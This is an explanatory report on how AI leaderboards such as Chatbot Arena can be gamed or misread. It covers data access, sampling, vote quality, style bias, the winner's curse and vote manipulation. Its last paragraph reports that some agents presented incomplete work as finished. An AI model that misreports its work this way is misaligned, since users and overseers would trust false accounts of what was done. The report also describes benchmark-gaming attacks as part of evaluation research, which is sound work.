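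The Ladder may also explain why ordinary reuse seems to have done less damage than it could in theory. When researchers collected fresh data for well-known image-recognition tests, models' accuracy shifted but their relative progress largely held up. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who mainly respond to convincing improvements behave as if the Ladder were in place.

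Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show in a September paper that this protection can fail when a leaderboard has several criteria. Readers may care about coding, maths or safety in different proportions, so there are many ways to be best. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with these error rates on two tasks:

- the first makes 10% errors on task one and 90% on task two
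- the second makes 40% on both
- the third makes 90% on task one and 10% on task two

If the tasks count equally, the second model sets a record and the third doesn't, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about the third. If readers can also ask for the best model on task two alone, the third sets a record too. Developers learn a little more about the hidden questions from each new record.

Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. At that level, going from a thousand submissions to a million requires about 32 times as many questions. Few criteria are enough to reach it, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of k.

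They then attacked saved results from four real collections of language-model tests, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted thousands of routers, which randomly sent each question to one of two existing models, and combined them by majority vote into a final entry, much as in the yes-or-no example. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records on the overall score. In the other, it showed the task-by-task results of every router that no earlier router had matched or beaten on all tasks. A "false winner" came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the attack.

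| Collection of tests | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task-by-task results |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of 250 trials. On HELM Lite, showing the task results raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. On the other three, even the more restricted feedback gave poor protection.

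These deliberate attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any developer is likely to make by accident. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. But the earlier reassuring results came mostly from contests with one main score, so they are a weak guide to leaderboards that publish a separate score for each skill.

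Arena also publishes separate rankings for coding, creative writing and other categories, which gives developers a lot of feedback. But suiting last month's voters by chance doesn't help a model with next month's voters unless they ask the same questions.

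## How votes and data flow to the developers who take part most

Some questions on Arena recur from month to month, and a developer with many models on the site sees more of them than its rivals do. Singh and colleagues argue that this creates a second feedback loop, separate from selective disclosure. A developer with more models and more battles receives more prompts and votes. If it trains its next model on them, that model may score higher. Arena shows high-scoring models more often, so a higher score brings the developer more data.

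### What a developer gets from a battle

When a visitor enters a prompt, Arena sends it to both models. A company that runs its own model therefore receives every prompt the model answers, whether or not the visitor votes. The developer of an open-weight model may receive none, because another company often runs the model. Under Arena's policy at the time of the audit, such a developer could use public data or ask for 20% of the data from battles involving its own models.

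Cohere used both routes. It obtained 43,729 battles from March 2024 to March 2025 by asking for them. It collected 567,319 entries through its own servers between November 2024 and April 2025, about 13 times as many in half the time, though some were blank or belonged to longer conversations.

The 20% of the data that developers could request included visitors' preferences, which prompts alone don't show. Arena also shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help improve them. Private testing can therefore supply training material as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, so each extra variant brought in roughly as many prompts as the first.

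### How unequal the shares are

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its public models had been in. They put OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had an estimated 62.8%, while Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley combined had less than 1%.

| Type of model | Number of models | Estimated share of data | Average share per model |
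|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

(The audit separates the two kinds of open model by licence. The number of proprietary models is what remains of its total of 243.)

On average, a proprietary model got about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one, a much smaller gap than the one in total data between OpenAI and a university. Much of the difference between developers comes from how many models they enter. That fits the proposed loop, but it also means the totals alone aren't evidence of favouritism.

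LMArena objected that the audit put open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%, because the audit had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The objection doesn't apply to the audit's full figures, in which two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%. That is close to LMArena's number, and either figure leaves about 60% for proprietary models.

In a later post, LMArena wrote that over 40% of battles include an open model. Each battle has places for two models, so open models' share of all places can be well below 40%. If Arena paired models at random, open models would need only about 23% of the places to appear in 40% of the battles.

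Battle counts leave out private battles, so they probably understate the share of data going to companies that test many variants. They also count prompts as going to open-weight developers when someone else's servers received them. Both errors make the data look more evenly spread than it was, so the inequality is the best-supported part of the loop, even if the exact percentages are rough.

### Why some models appear more often

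Singh and colleagues also calculated sampling rates, the share of a day's battles in which a model appears, from the battles they collected in early 2025. If 50 models shared the battles equally, each would appear in 4% of them. The highest daily rate for any OpenAI or Google model was 34%. The highest was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

These rates come from small samples. OpenAI's is based on 34 of 100 battles on one day, Google's on 52 of 152, and Reka's on 5 of 151. OpenAI's true rate that day was probably between 25% and 44%, and Reka's between 1% and 8%, so the gap between them is much too large to be due to chance.

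The comparison exaggerates the usual difference between developers because it uses each developer's highest rate for any model on any day. Google had 18 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high rate. Many models from large companies appeared rarely. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini peaked at 4.4% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.7%, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 reached 13%.

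Newness explains some of this. LMArena says it shows new models more often to collect votes quickly, and a model in 34% of battles reaches 1,000 votes more than eight times as fast as one in 4%. OpenAI's 34% was for GPT-4.5, on the day after the release date in the model's name, and Google's was for an unreleased model code-named "enigma". But Reka's entry was unreleased too, and Allen AI's OLMo 2, new that month, also got only 3.3%.

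The other part of the explanation is that Arena favours models that are already winning. In its reply to the audit, LMArena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. This is a reasonable way to run a site that depends on volunteers, who presumably come back more often if the answers are good. It may also help readers, because scores at the top are close and need many votes to separate. But it means that high scores lead to more data under Arena's stated policy.

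Arena's founders had proposed a different rule in their 2024 paper. It would choose each pair of models according to how much one more battle should reduce the uncertainty about the result:

weight of a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles between the pair and V is the variance of the result. With equal variances, a pair with 100 battles gets about 1,000 times the weight of a pair with 10,000. New models would still get extra battles, but a leading model would lose its priority as its results became more certain. Singh and colleagues found no sign that Arena was using the rule and recommended that it start.

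Arena says its scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling rates, because it reweights the votes. Reweighting can stop a frequently shown model from having too much influence on the scores, but it doesn't change which company received the prompts.

### Whether the prompts repeat

Old prompts help a new model only if the next month's visitors ask similar things. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, but this includes repeats within the same month, so it is a poor measure of the value of old data. Of December's prompts, 7.3% appeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

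LMArena says that around 70% of prompts each month are fresh, and that no model can therefore predict which prompts it will get. The 70% figure is compatible with the audit, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the other 30% of prompts are not fresh.

Still, memorizing old questions could bring only a modest gain. Suppose 7.3% of January's battles reuse a question from December, and training on those questions raises a model's win rate on them from 50% to 70%. Its overall win rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, which would raise its score by roughly 10 Arena points. The real gain would be smaller, because no developer sees all of December's prompts.

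Recent data could help developers more by showing what kinds of questions visitors ask. Between April 2023 and December 2024, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7%. The share in Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer with a steady supply of prompts could notice such changes and adjust its training sooner than one that relied on old public data.

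### The training experiment

To measure the value of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command family. The versions received the same amount of further training, 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and differed only in the mix of data. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code.

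The researchers tested the results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team had selected from the site. A language model, rather than human voters, reads two answers to each prompt and decides which is better. In this experiment the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one of the two answers always came from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran the multiple-choice test MMLU.

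| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain the audit's abstract reports as "112%". Most of the improvement came with the first 30%. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the jump from 23.5% to 42.7% is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. The researchers trained each mix only once and did not tune the settings. They consider the result conservative because large developers may have 5 to 10 times as much Arena data as the study used.

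LMArena replied that a gain on ArenaHard is no evidence of a gain on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automated judge and no human votes. Against this, the audit cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. That is impressive, but it describes models that developers built in the usual ways. Training on Arena samples could teach a model to write answers that GPT-4o, as the judge, favors more than people do, and the correlation would then be a poor guide to that model's ranking on Arena.

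LMArena is right that the experiment can't show how large any gain would be on the live site. Entering the three 7B models on Arena would have tested that directly. Still, a gain of zero would be surprising, since ArenaHard's prompts came from Arena's visitors. Arena has also since adopted automated judging. According to its *Product Changelog*, it launched a service in July 2026 that ranks models with reward models, which predict people's preferences and are built from millions of its users' choices. Unlike GPT-4o in the experiment, such a judge learns from real votes, but its rankings aren't live votes either.

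It is also unclear what the model learned from the Arena samples. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model could become much better at conversation in general without improving on it. The mix without Arena data may also have contained little ordinary conversation. A fairer comparison would have replaced the Arena samples with conversations from another chat service and tested all the models on open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena. Gains only on Arena's questions would be overfitting, while gains on the outside questions as well would show that Arena data is useful training data, which some developers have more of than others.

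### Whether developers train on it

Developers use at least the public conversations from the site. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google reports that it used the prompts, but not the answers, from a public set of a million conversations released by Arena's founders. A larger Google model wrote most of the new answers. According to the same report, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 1218 on Arena, ahead of Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B at 1206. Google also changed many other things about the model and did not measure how much the prompts contributed. Any other developer could have used the same set, so this is not an example of privileged access.

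The evidence about privately collected data is indirect. LMArena says it returns a percentage of its data to developers to help them improve their models, and that users' preferences "have already changed how models are trained". It presents this as a benefit to the public. A company that receives such data and cares about its rank probably uses some of it. Singh and colleagues believe developers do, but give no case in which one trained on its private Arena data and then rose in the ranking. They point out that a developer can also benefit without training on the data, for example by using it to decide how much coding or Russian to include in its other training material.

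Developers have other ways to learn what people like. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer paid close attention to conversational quality. Human annotators rated and compared answers, and the developer used their judgments to calibrate an automated judge for an "in-house arena" and a reward model for training. The training prompts came from public collections. Beam joined Arena's text leaderboard in October 2026. If other companies do the same, a large laboratory's high score could reflect its spending on annotators more than its share of Arena's prompts.

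### Retired models and changing questions

Arena can't keep every model in battles, and some disappear because their developers stop running them. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models as "silently deprecated", meaning they averaged ten or fewer battles in the data for March and April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

The 205 models seem to include some that were on Arena's official list. The audit's percentages for each type of model imply that about 38 were listed and about 167 were not, and 167 is still a large number to retire without notice. The share of inactive models differed fairly little by type, at about 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. But Arena had officially listed 30% of the proprietary models and only 2.4% of the open-weight ones.

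Retiring a model freezes its score, but its old battles still count toward the scores of the models it fought. This does no harm as long as visitors keep asking the same kinds of questions, but if the questions change, the old results can put the remaining models in the wrong order.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two tasks. Most of the first 1,000 battles used task one, and most of the next 1,000 used task two. D was weak at the first task and strong at the second. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on task one but only 20% on task two. In one version of the simulation all four models were included throughout, and in the other D was removed halfway.

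In a simple case, the first half uses only task one and the second half only task two. If ties count as half a win and every pair is compared equally often, the full history gives the order A, B, D, C. If D retires halfway, B and C keep their early wins against it and never face it on the task it is good at. The order becomes B, A, C, D, so all four models change places. D is now last, although it would come second on task two alone, which is what visitors now ask about.

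Reweighting can't fix this, because the votes that would show D's strength don't exist. The simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is on Arena. Few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of their battles with a rival to winning 80%, and with hundreds of models in the calculation, each retirement should matter less.

But the questions on Arena do change. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it reported that these chats brought longer, harder prompts and more coding. Models that had left before the experiment began in March have no votes from such chats. The voters may be changing as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines how people's standards rise while the models they judge stay fixed. Higher standards could reorder the models if voters became stricter about particular faults,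 but not if they affected both answers equally. Returning a sample of retired models to battles for a few weeks would show how far their old scores have drifted.

Retirement also means that more models are compared only indirectly. The Bradley-Terry method can rank two models that never met by using a chain of battles that connects them. For this to work, however the models are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. In a second simulation, with seven models, Singh and colleagues restricted which models could be paired and got the wrong order for four of them. They didn't show that Arena's record had split into separate groups, and this seems unlikely while each new model is paired with several established ones.

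A more realistic concern is that the inferred comparisons may be inaccurate. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that an assumption behind such rankings fails in Arena's data, so predicted results between related versions of a model can be wrong. Arena often retires a model because a newer version has arrived, and readers can then estimate how much better the new one is only from old battles and the calculation.

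### Sampling, retirement and data sharing in 2026

LMArena promised in its reply to mark retired models clearly, and by April 2026 it had a public list of every model it had retired from battles. Arena's policy of 30 April still allows retirement for broad reasons, including when there is a newer model in the same series or when several developers offer cheaper and strictly better models. The old rule at least required 3,000 votes first, although Singh and colleagues found its other conditions too vague to check.

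The April policy describes sampling as "typically uniform", with exceptions such as extra battles for new and leading models. A newer version of Arena's policy keeps the general exception for "overall user experience" but drops those examples, so readers learn less about which models benefit. Both versions require at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so unreleased models can fill up to 40% of all places. Neither version gives the actual rates, so the measurements from early 2025 can't show how unequal sampling is now.

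Developers with a model on Arena receive current prompts, while outside researchers work with public data that is more than a year old. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a study from September, used the latest public release of Arena conversations, which held 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. In November, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) still relied on that release and an older one from 2024. Arena had counted more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by late June 2026, so the 2025 release amounts to about one vote in 600.

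In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed that Arena release all its data. Limits on future collection would leave early participants with the data they already had, and rich laboratories could buy similar data elsewhere. If everyone could train on all of Arena's data, extra private data would add little. The proposal fits a paper Dominguez-Olmedo had recently co-written, which concluded that training for a test is unfair only if some developers can do much more of it than others. Chen and colleagues later studied a similar remedy, giving every model the same training before a test. Releasing all the data would make the contest fairer between developers, but it might also lead all of them to train their models harder to please Arena's voters. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this, and thinks it would make people consider how much a high rank there should matter.

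A full release would also expose far more of what visitors type, and Arena, which now sells evaluations, has a commercial reason to keep some of its data. Singh and colleagues suggested the smaller step of regularly publishing which models Arena tested, how often each appeared and against which opponents. If that record included unreleased models, it would show how unequal the battles are without revealing any conversations.

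## What crowd votes measure and how firm the ranks are

Even if every developer had the same access to Arena's prompts, the ranking could only be as good as its votes. Voters may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with the model's capability, chance may decide the order of nearly equal models, and someone may cheat. Collecting more votes can fix only the effect of chance. It makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it, and it measures a misleading preference more precisely without correcting it.

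### How well the crowd judges

The case for crowd votes starts with Arena's blind voting, which keeps famous names from swaying voters, and with the variety of questions voters ask. Chiang and colleagues found 600 topic clusters among early prompts, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts. They also found that the crowd agreed with graduate students, who served as experts, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other.

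The crowd's mistakes did affect the size of the gaps between models. GPT-4 Turbo beat the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of battles according to the crowd, and in 87% and 89% of the same battles according to the two experts. These win rates correspond to gaps on the Arena scale of about 250 points for the crowd and about 330 and 370 for the experts. The crowd also gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo than either expert did.

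Careless voting would produce this pattern. If a share e of voters click at random and the rest judge correctly, a true win rate p appears as

observed win rate = p × (1 − e) + e/2

If a fifth of voters clicked at random, a true win rate of 88% would look like 80%. Random mistakes bring the scores closer together but favour no particular model, so with enough votes the order should mostly stay the same. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer are more serious, because they can change the order however many people vote.

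Missed factual errors may be the more serious problem, since they help models that sound confident when they are wrong. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that individual annotators were likely to miss factual errors in medical answers that an adjudicator later confirmed. The researchers also found missed errors in a second collection of chatbot answers to patients' questions, but there they checked only 124 passages where an AI judge had disagreed with the original label, so this check can't show how often annotators miss errors in general. These annotators were looking for errors, so a visitor who is just picking the better answer probably misses more.

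Arena now offers a ranking adjusted for accuracy, which suggests that votes alone don't reward accuracy well. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. The adjusted ranking gives accuracy 25% of the weight by default, and Arena says a model that isn't factual has essentially no chance of first place at that weight. As of July 2026, readers had to switch the adjustment on themselves.

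The evidence on consistency is more encouraging. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change. Among people who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, even though voters had become more likely to call both answers bad. For 14 pairs of models with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of voters who did so rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became stricter over time, and later arrivals were stricter from their first recorded vote.

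Asking which answer is better therefore seems to give a steadier measure than asking whether an answer is good. But a ranking built this way can't show whether even the top-ranked model is good enough for a particular job.

AI judges are not clearly better than the crowd. In the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 76% to 81% of cases, about as often as the crowd did. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

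### Length, formatting and tone

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation was the reason. The group added four features of an answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With a and b for the strengths of two models,

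log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, the calculation starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then puts the result on a common scale with the other features. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 words against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 words against 20 gives 0.33.

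The calculation can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes the difference to length. The resulting score estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of battles between otherwise equal models. That advantage equals about 43 Arena points, slightly more than the 39 that separated first place from twentieth in November 2026.

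| Model | Rank with no correction | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

(Tied models shared a rank, which is why three of these start in sixth place.)

The correction left the leader in first place but moved Grok-2 mini down 12 places and Claude 3 Opus up six. A buyer choosing between those two models would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions of the table, although both used the same votes.

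The corrected version may still be wrong. LMSYS did not assign length at random, and it points out that longer answers may also be better. A step-by-step solution to a reasoning problem takes more words and is more likely to be correct, so the correction could take away credit that a model deserves. The correction also adjusts only for the features on the list. A randomized experiment could vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

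LMArena next considered whether an agreeable tone influences votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes newer models as more emotionally expressive and adds two features to the calculation: the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive. The same objection applies, and Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany a better answer.

Arena has kept style control, and the historical tables it released in April 2026 include versions with and without it for text, vision, search and documents. A developer can therefore quote whichever version ranks its model higher, unless readers ask which one it used.

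### Who votes and what they ask

The questions people ask can affect the rankings as much as their taste does. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge GPT-4's answers against those of Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. On the Arena scale, these win rates correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. The samples are small, but if a site's visitors asked mostly for film recommendations, the two models would look almost equal.

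Arena's founders expected their early voters to be hobbyists and researchers. That description may be out of date, since Arena had more than 10 million users a month by June 2026, though a larger crowd isn't necessarily more representative. Arena also ranks models separately on prompts from expert contributors and on prompts associated with particular occupations. The person who writes a prompt also casts the vote, so these rankings use different voters as well as different prompts.

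The French government runs an arena with a very different crowd. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the free public site, which opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users write their own prompts and vote blind, as on Arena. About 89% of the prompts are in French, compared with only 1.5% of the million conversations in an earlier public collection from Arena's founders.

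compar:IA also recruits people who might never look for an AI leaderboard. Schools and universities use it widely, and a national online course in digital skills was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of the topics, which probably reflects this. Termignon and colleagues regard participation as spontaneous because the site offers no payment, rankings or badges, but that description fits a curious adult better than a pupil whose teacher has opened the site in class.

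Since November 2025, compar:IA has published its own leaderboard, updated weekly. It also uses the Bradley-Terry model and combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages. Termignon and colleagues describe the ranks as indicative, not definitive, because they depend on who takes part and what they ask.

A model that ranks high with both crowds is more likely to be widely liked than one that leads only on Arena. If the rankings differ, it may simply be because one model writes better French. Neither crowd is the correct one, but a French school choosing a model should probably give more weight to compar:IA's voters, however many votes Arena collects.

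### How few votes can change first place

Even among voters of one kind, the top ranks can depend on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking. The recalculation confirms any change they report, but the method could miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

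In a historical collection of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes that decided first place, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

An upset moves a score more than an expected result does, but the effect is still tiny. If a leading model has 5,000 battles, removing one surprising loss raises its score by about a sixth of a point, and removing two raises it by about a third. The standard error of its score would be about 5 points. Removing two votes can therefore swap only models with almost identical scores, which a reader who checked the confidence intervals would already have considered tied.

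| Results | Who decided the winner | Removals that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | The match | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

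Fragile ranks don't necessarily mean that voters judged badly. Basketball games have clear winners, yet removing 17 of more than 100,000 games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranks were firmer because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compared only six models, so its leaders may have been further apart.

This is a worst-case test, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. But in some arenas, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for confidence intervals lost that position when Huang and colleagues removed a small fraction of the votes. They also cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

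More votes do help here, but the number required depends heavily on the gap. If each score's standard error is about 347/√n after n votes, as in a contest between equals, separating two models with 95% confidence takes roughly

n ≈ (963 / gap in points)²

votes for each. About 600 votes each would separate first place from twentieth in the November table. Separating neighbours only 2 points apart would take some 230,000 each, far more than the leader had. Arena can support the claim that a model belongs near the top long before it can say which of two neighbours is better.

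### The winner's curse

Private testing inflates a score when a developer publishes its highest-scoring variant, because that variant probably benefited from luck. Ranking models on a public leaderboard has a similar effect, even if each developer submits only one, because the top score also tends to be partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

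*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 14 fixed benchmarks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks from real projects. Two of the 173 systems tied for first place, each solving 79.2% of the tasks.

To estimate how much of that was luck, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked all the systems again. They noted how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500, and repeated this 5,000 times. The correction for first place is

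√(268/500) × average excess of the winner's score

The square root adjusts for the smaller number of tasks in each draw. Each draw uses fewer than 500 tasks so that nearly tied systems can change order by chance. The correction came to 0.9 percentage points, which lowers the two leaders to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The top three systems came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of them. For each system, the researchers took the range of ranks that covered at least 80% of the draws, then put systems in one tier if their ranges all shared a rank. The top tier had 13 systems at 80% coverage and 24 at 95%, so its size depends partly on how cautious a reader wants to be.

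To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after it. Twelve benchmarks had several models in the top tier, and two had a clear leader. The worst case was a LiveBench test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, where the leader's score fell from 86.8 to 82.9 and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

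Xu and colleagues did not study arena votes, but their reasoning applies there too. Later votes shrink the error on Arena, as they do for privately tested variants, whereas a fixed benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to halve its error. Arena's rank spreads already serve much of the purpose of tiers.

### Deliberate manipulation

Unlike random variation, votes from a developer's supporters favour a particular model. In November 2026 *Leaderboard Hacking* tested several ways to push a chosen model up a ranking, using about 100,000 stored Arena votes on 55 models. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try them on the live ranking.

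| Method | Limit on what the researchers added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Prompts that suit the chosen model | 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Copies of other models | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | Both | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases, and only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined method. Dishonest votes moved 23 models by more than ten places, but models near the top were harder to move. A rise of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close rivals gained most, because gaining a few points moved them past several rivals at once.

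Choosing prompts that favour a model is the hardest case to call cheating, because the model's supporters can vote honestly every time while asking about things it does well. An enthusiastic community that prefers one model for its own language could raise that model's rank in the same way without intending to.

The results generously assume that no filter removes the added votes and that dishonest voters can tell which models they are judging. In the researchers' tests, identification was fairly accurate for open-weight models and much less so for closed ones. The test of favourable prompts reused stored battles from groups as small as 20 battles. A model can do very well in 20 battles by luck, and copying them thousands of times makes that luck look like strength. New prompts of the same kind would probably help the model less.

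The researchers found that the required effort grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes. On Arena's main text table, 2% would have been about 185,000 votes in November 2026. The coding and search tables are closer in size to the stored data, so they are easier to move.

A large vote total may protect the ranks less than it appears to, because a new model has few votes of its own. A model with 5,000 votes would gain about 7 points from 100 extra wins against equal opponents, enough to pass roughly three neighbours near the top. This may help explain an earlier result by Min and colleagues, as summarized by Huang and colleagues, that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks.

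Arena already discards suspicious votes, but detection is imperfect. In an early test, Chiang and colleagues tried their detection method on 25 clearly abnormal users, such as one who sent "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. Someone who cheated on only a few votes would be harder to detect.

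*Leaderboard Hacking* recommends requiring voters to log in and stopping them from viewing many battles without voting. Giving each group of prompts equal weight would limit the effect of favourable prompts, and refusing to accept many similar models at once would limit copies. The researchers also tried giving more weight to wins by models that beat many others. With this weighting, the largest rise due to added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

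A rule that resists one kind of manipulation may be weak against another. Bradley-Terry rankings behave much like the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. Adding candidates can distort a Borda count, but *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* reports that a closely related rule, the average win rate, was the hardest to exploit by training on test data. The typical model would have had to train on 22 of 24 tasks to reach first place by win rate, compared with 13 by average score.

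### What Arena measures besides votes

Asking users to vote between two answers works better for conversations than for long tasks. An agent may spend an hour writing software, and few users want to inspect two versions of the result. However, *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes comparing 12 agents that operate a computer, and found striking reversals of their rankings on fixed benchmarks. The reversals show that the two methods measure different things, but they don't show which method is closer to measuring what users need.

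In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents that doesn't depend on such comparisons. Each user works with one agent, and Arena chooses the model behind it at random. The launch version used five signals. Three came from users: whether they marked a task as successful, whether their messages contained more praise than complaints, and whether they accepted the agent's work after correcting it. The other two came from the software: how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

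For each signal, Arena estimates

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result under a baseline mix

and then averages the five effects. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise save their hardest jobs for the model they trust most, which would make it look worse. The jobs are also closer to work than many chat prompts are. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, with code writing the largest category at 17.5%.

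A call to a nonexistent tool is a fault whatever the user prefers, so the software signals don't mix preference with capability. But most of the launch score depended on whether users were satisfied. Arena noticed that some agents presented incomplete work as finished, and a user who doesn't check the work may mark the task as a success.

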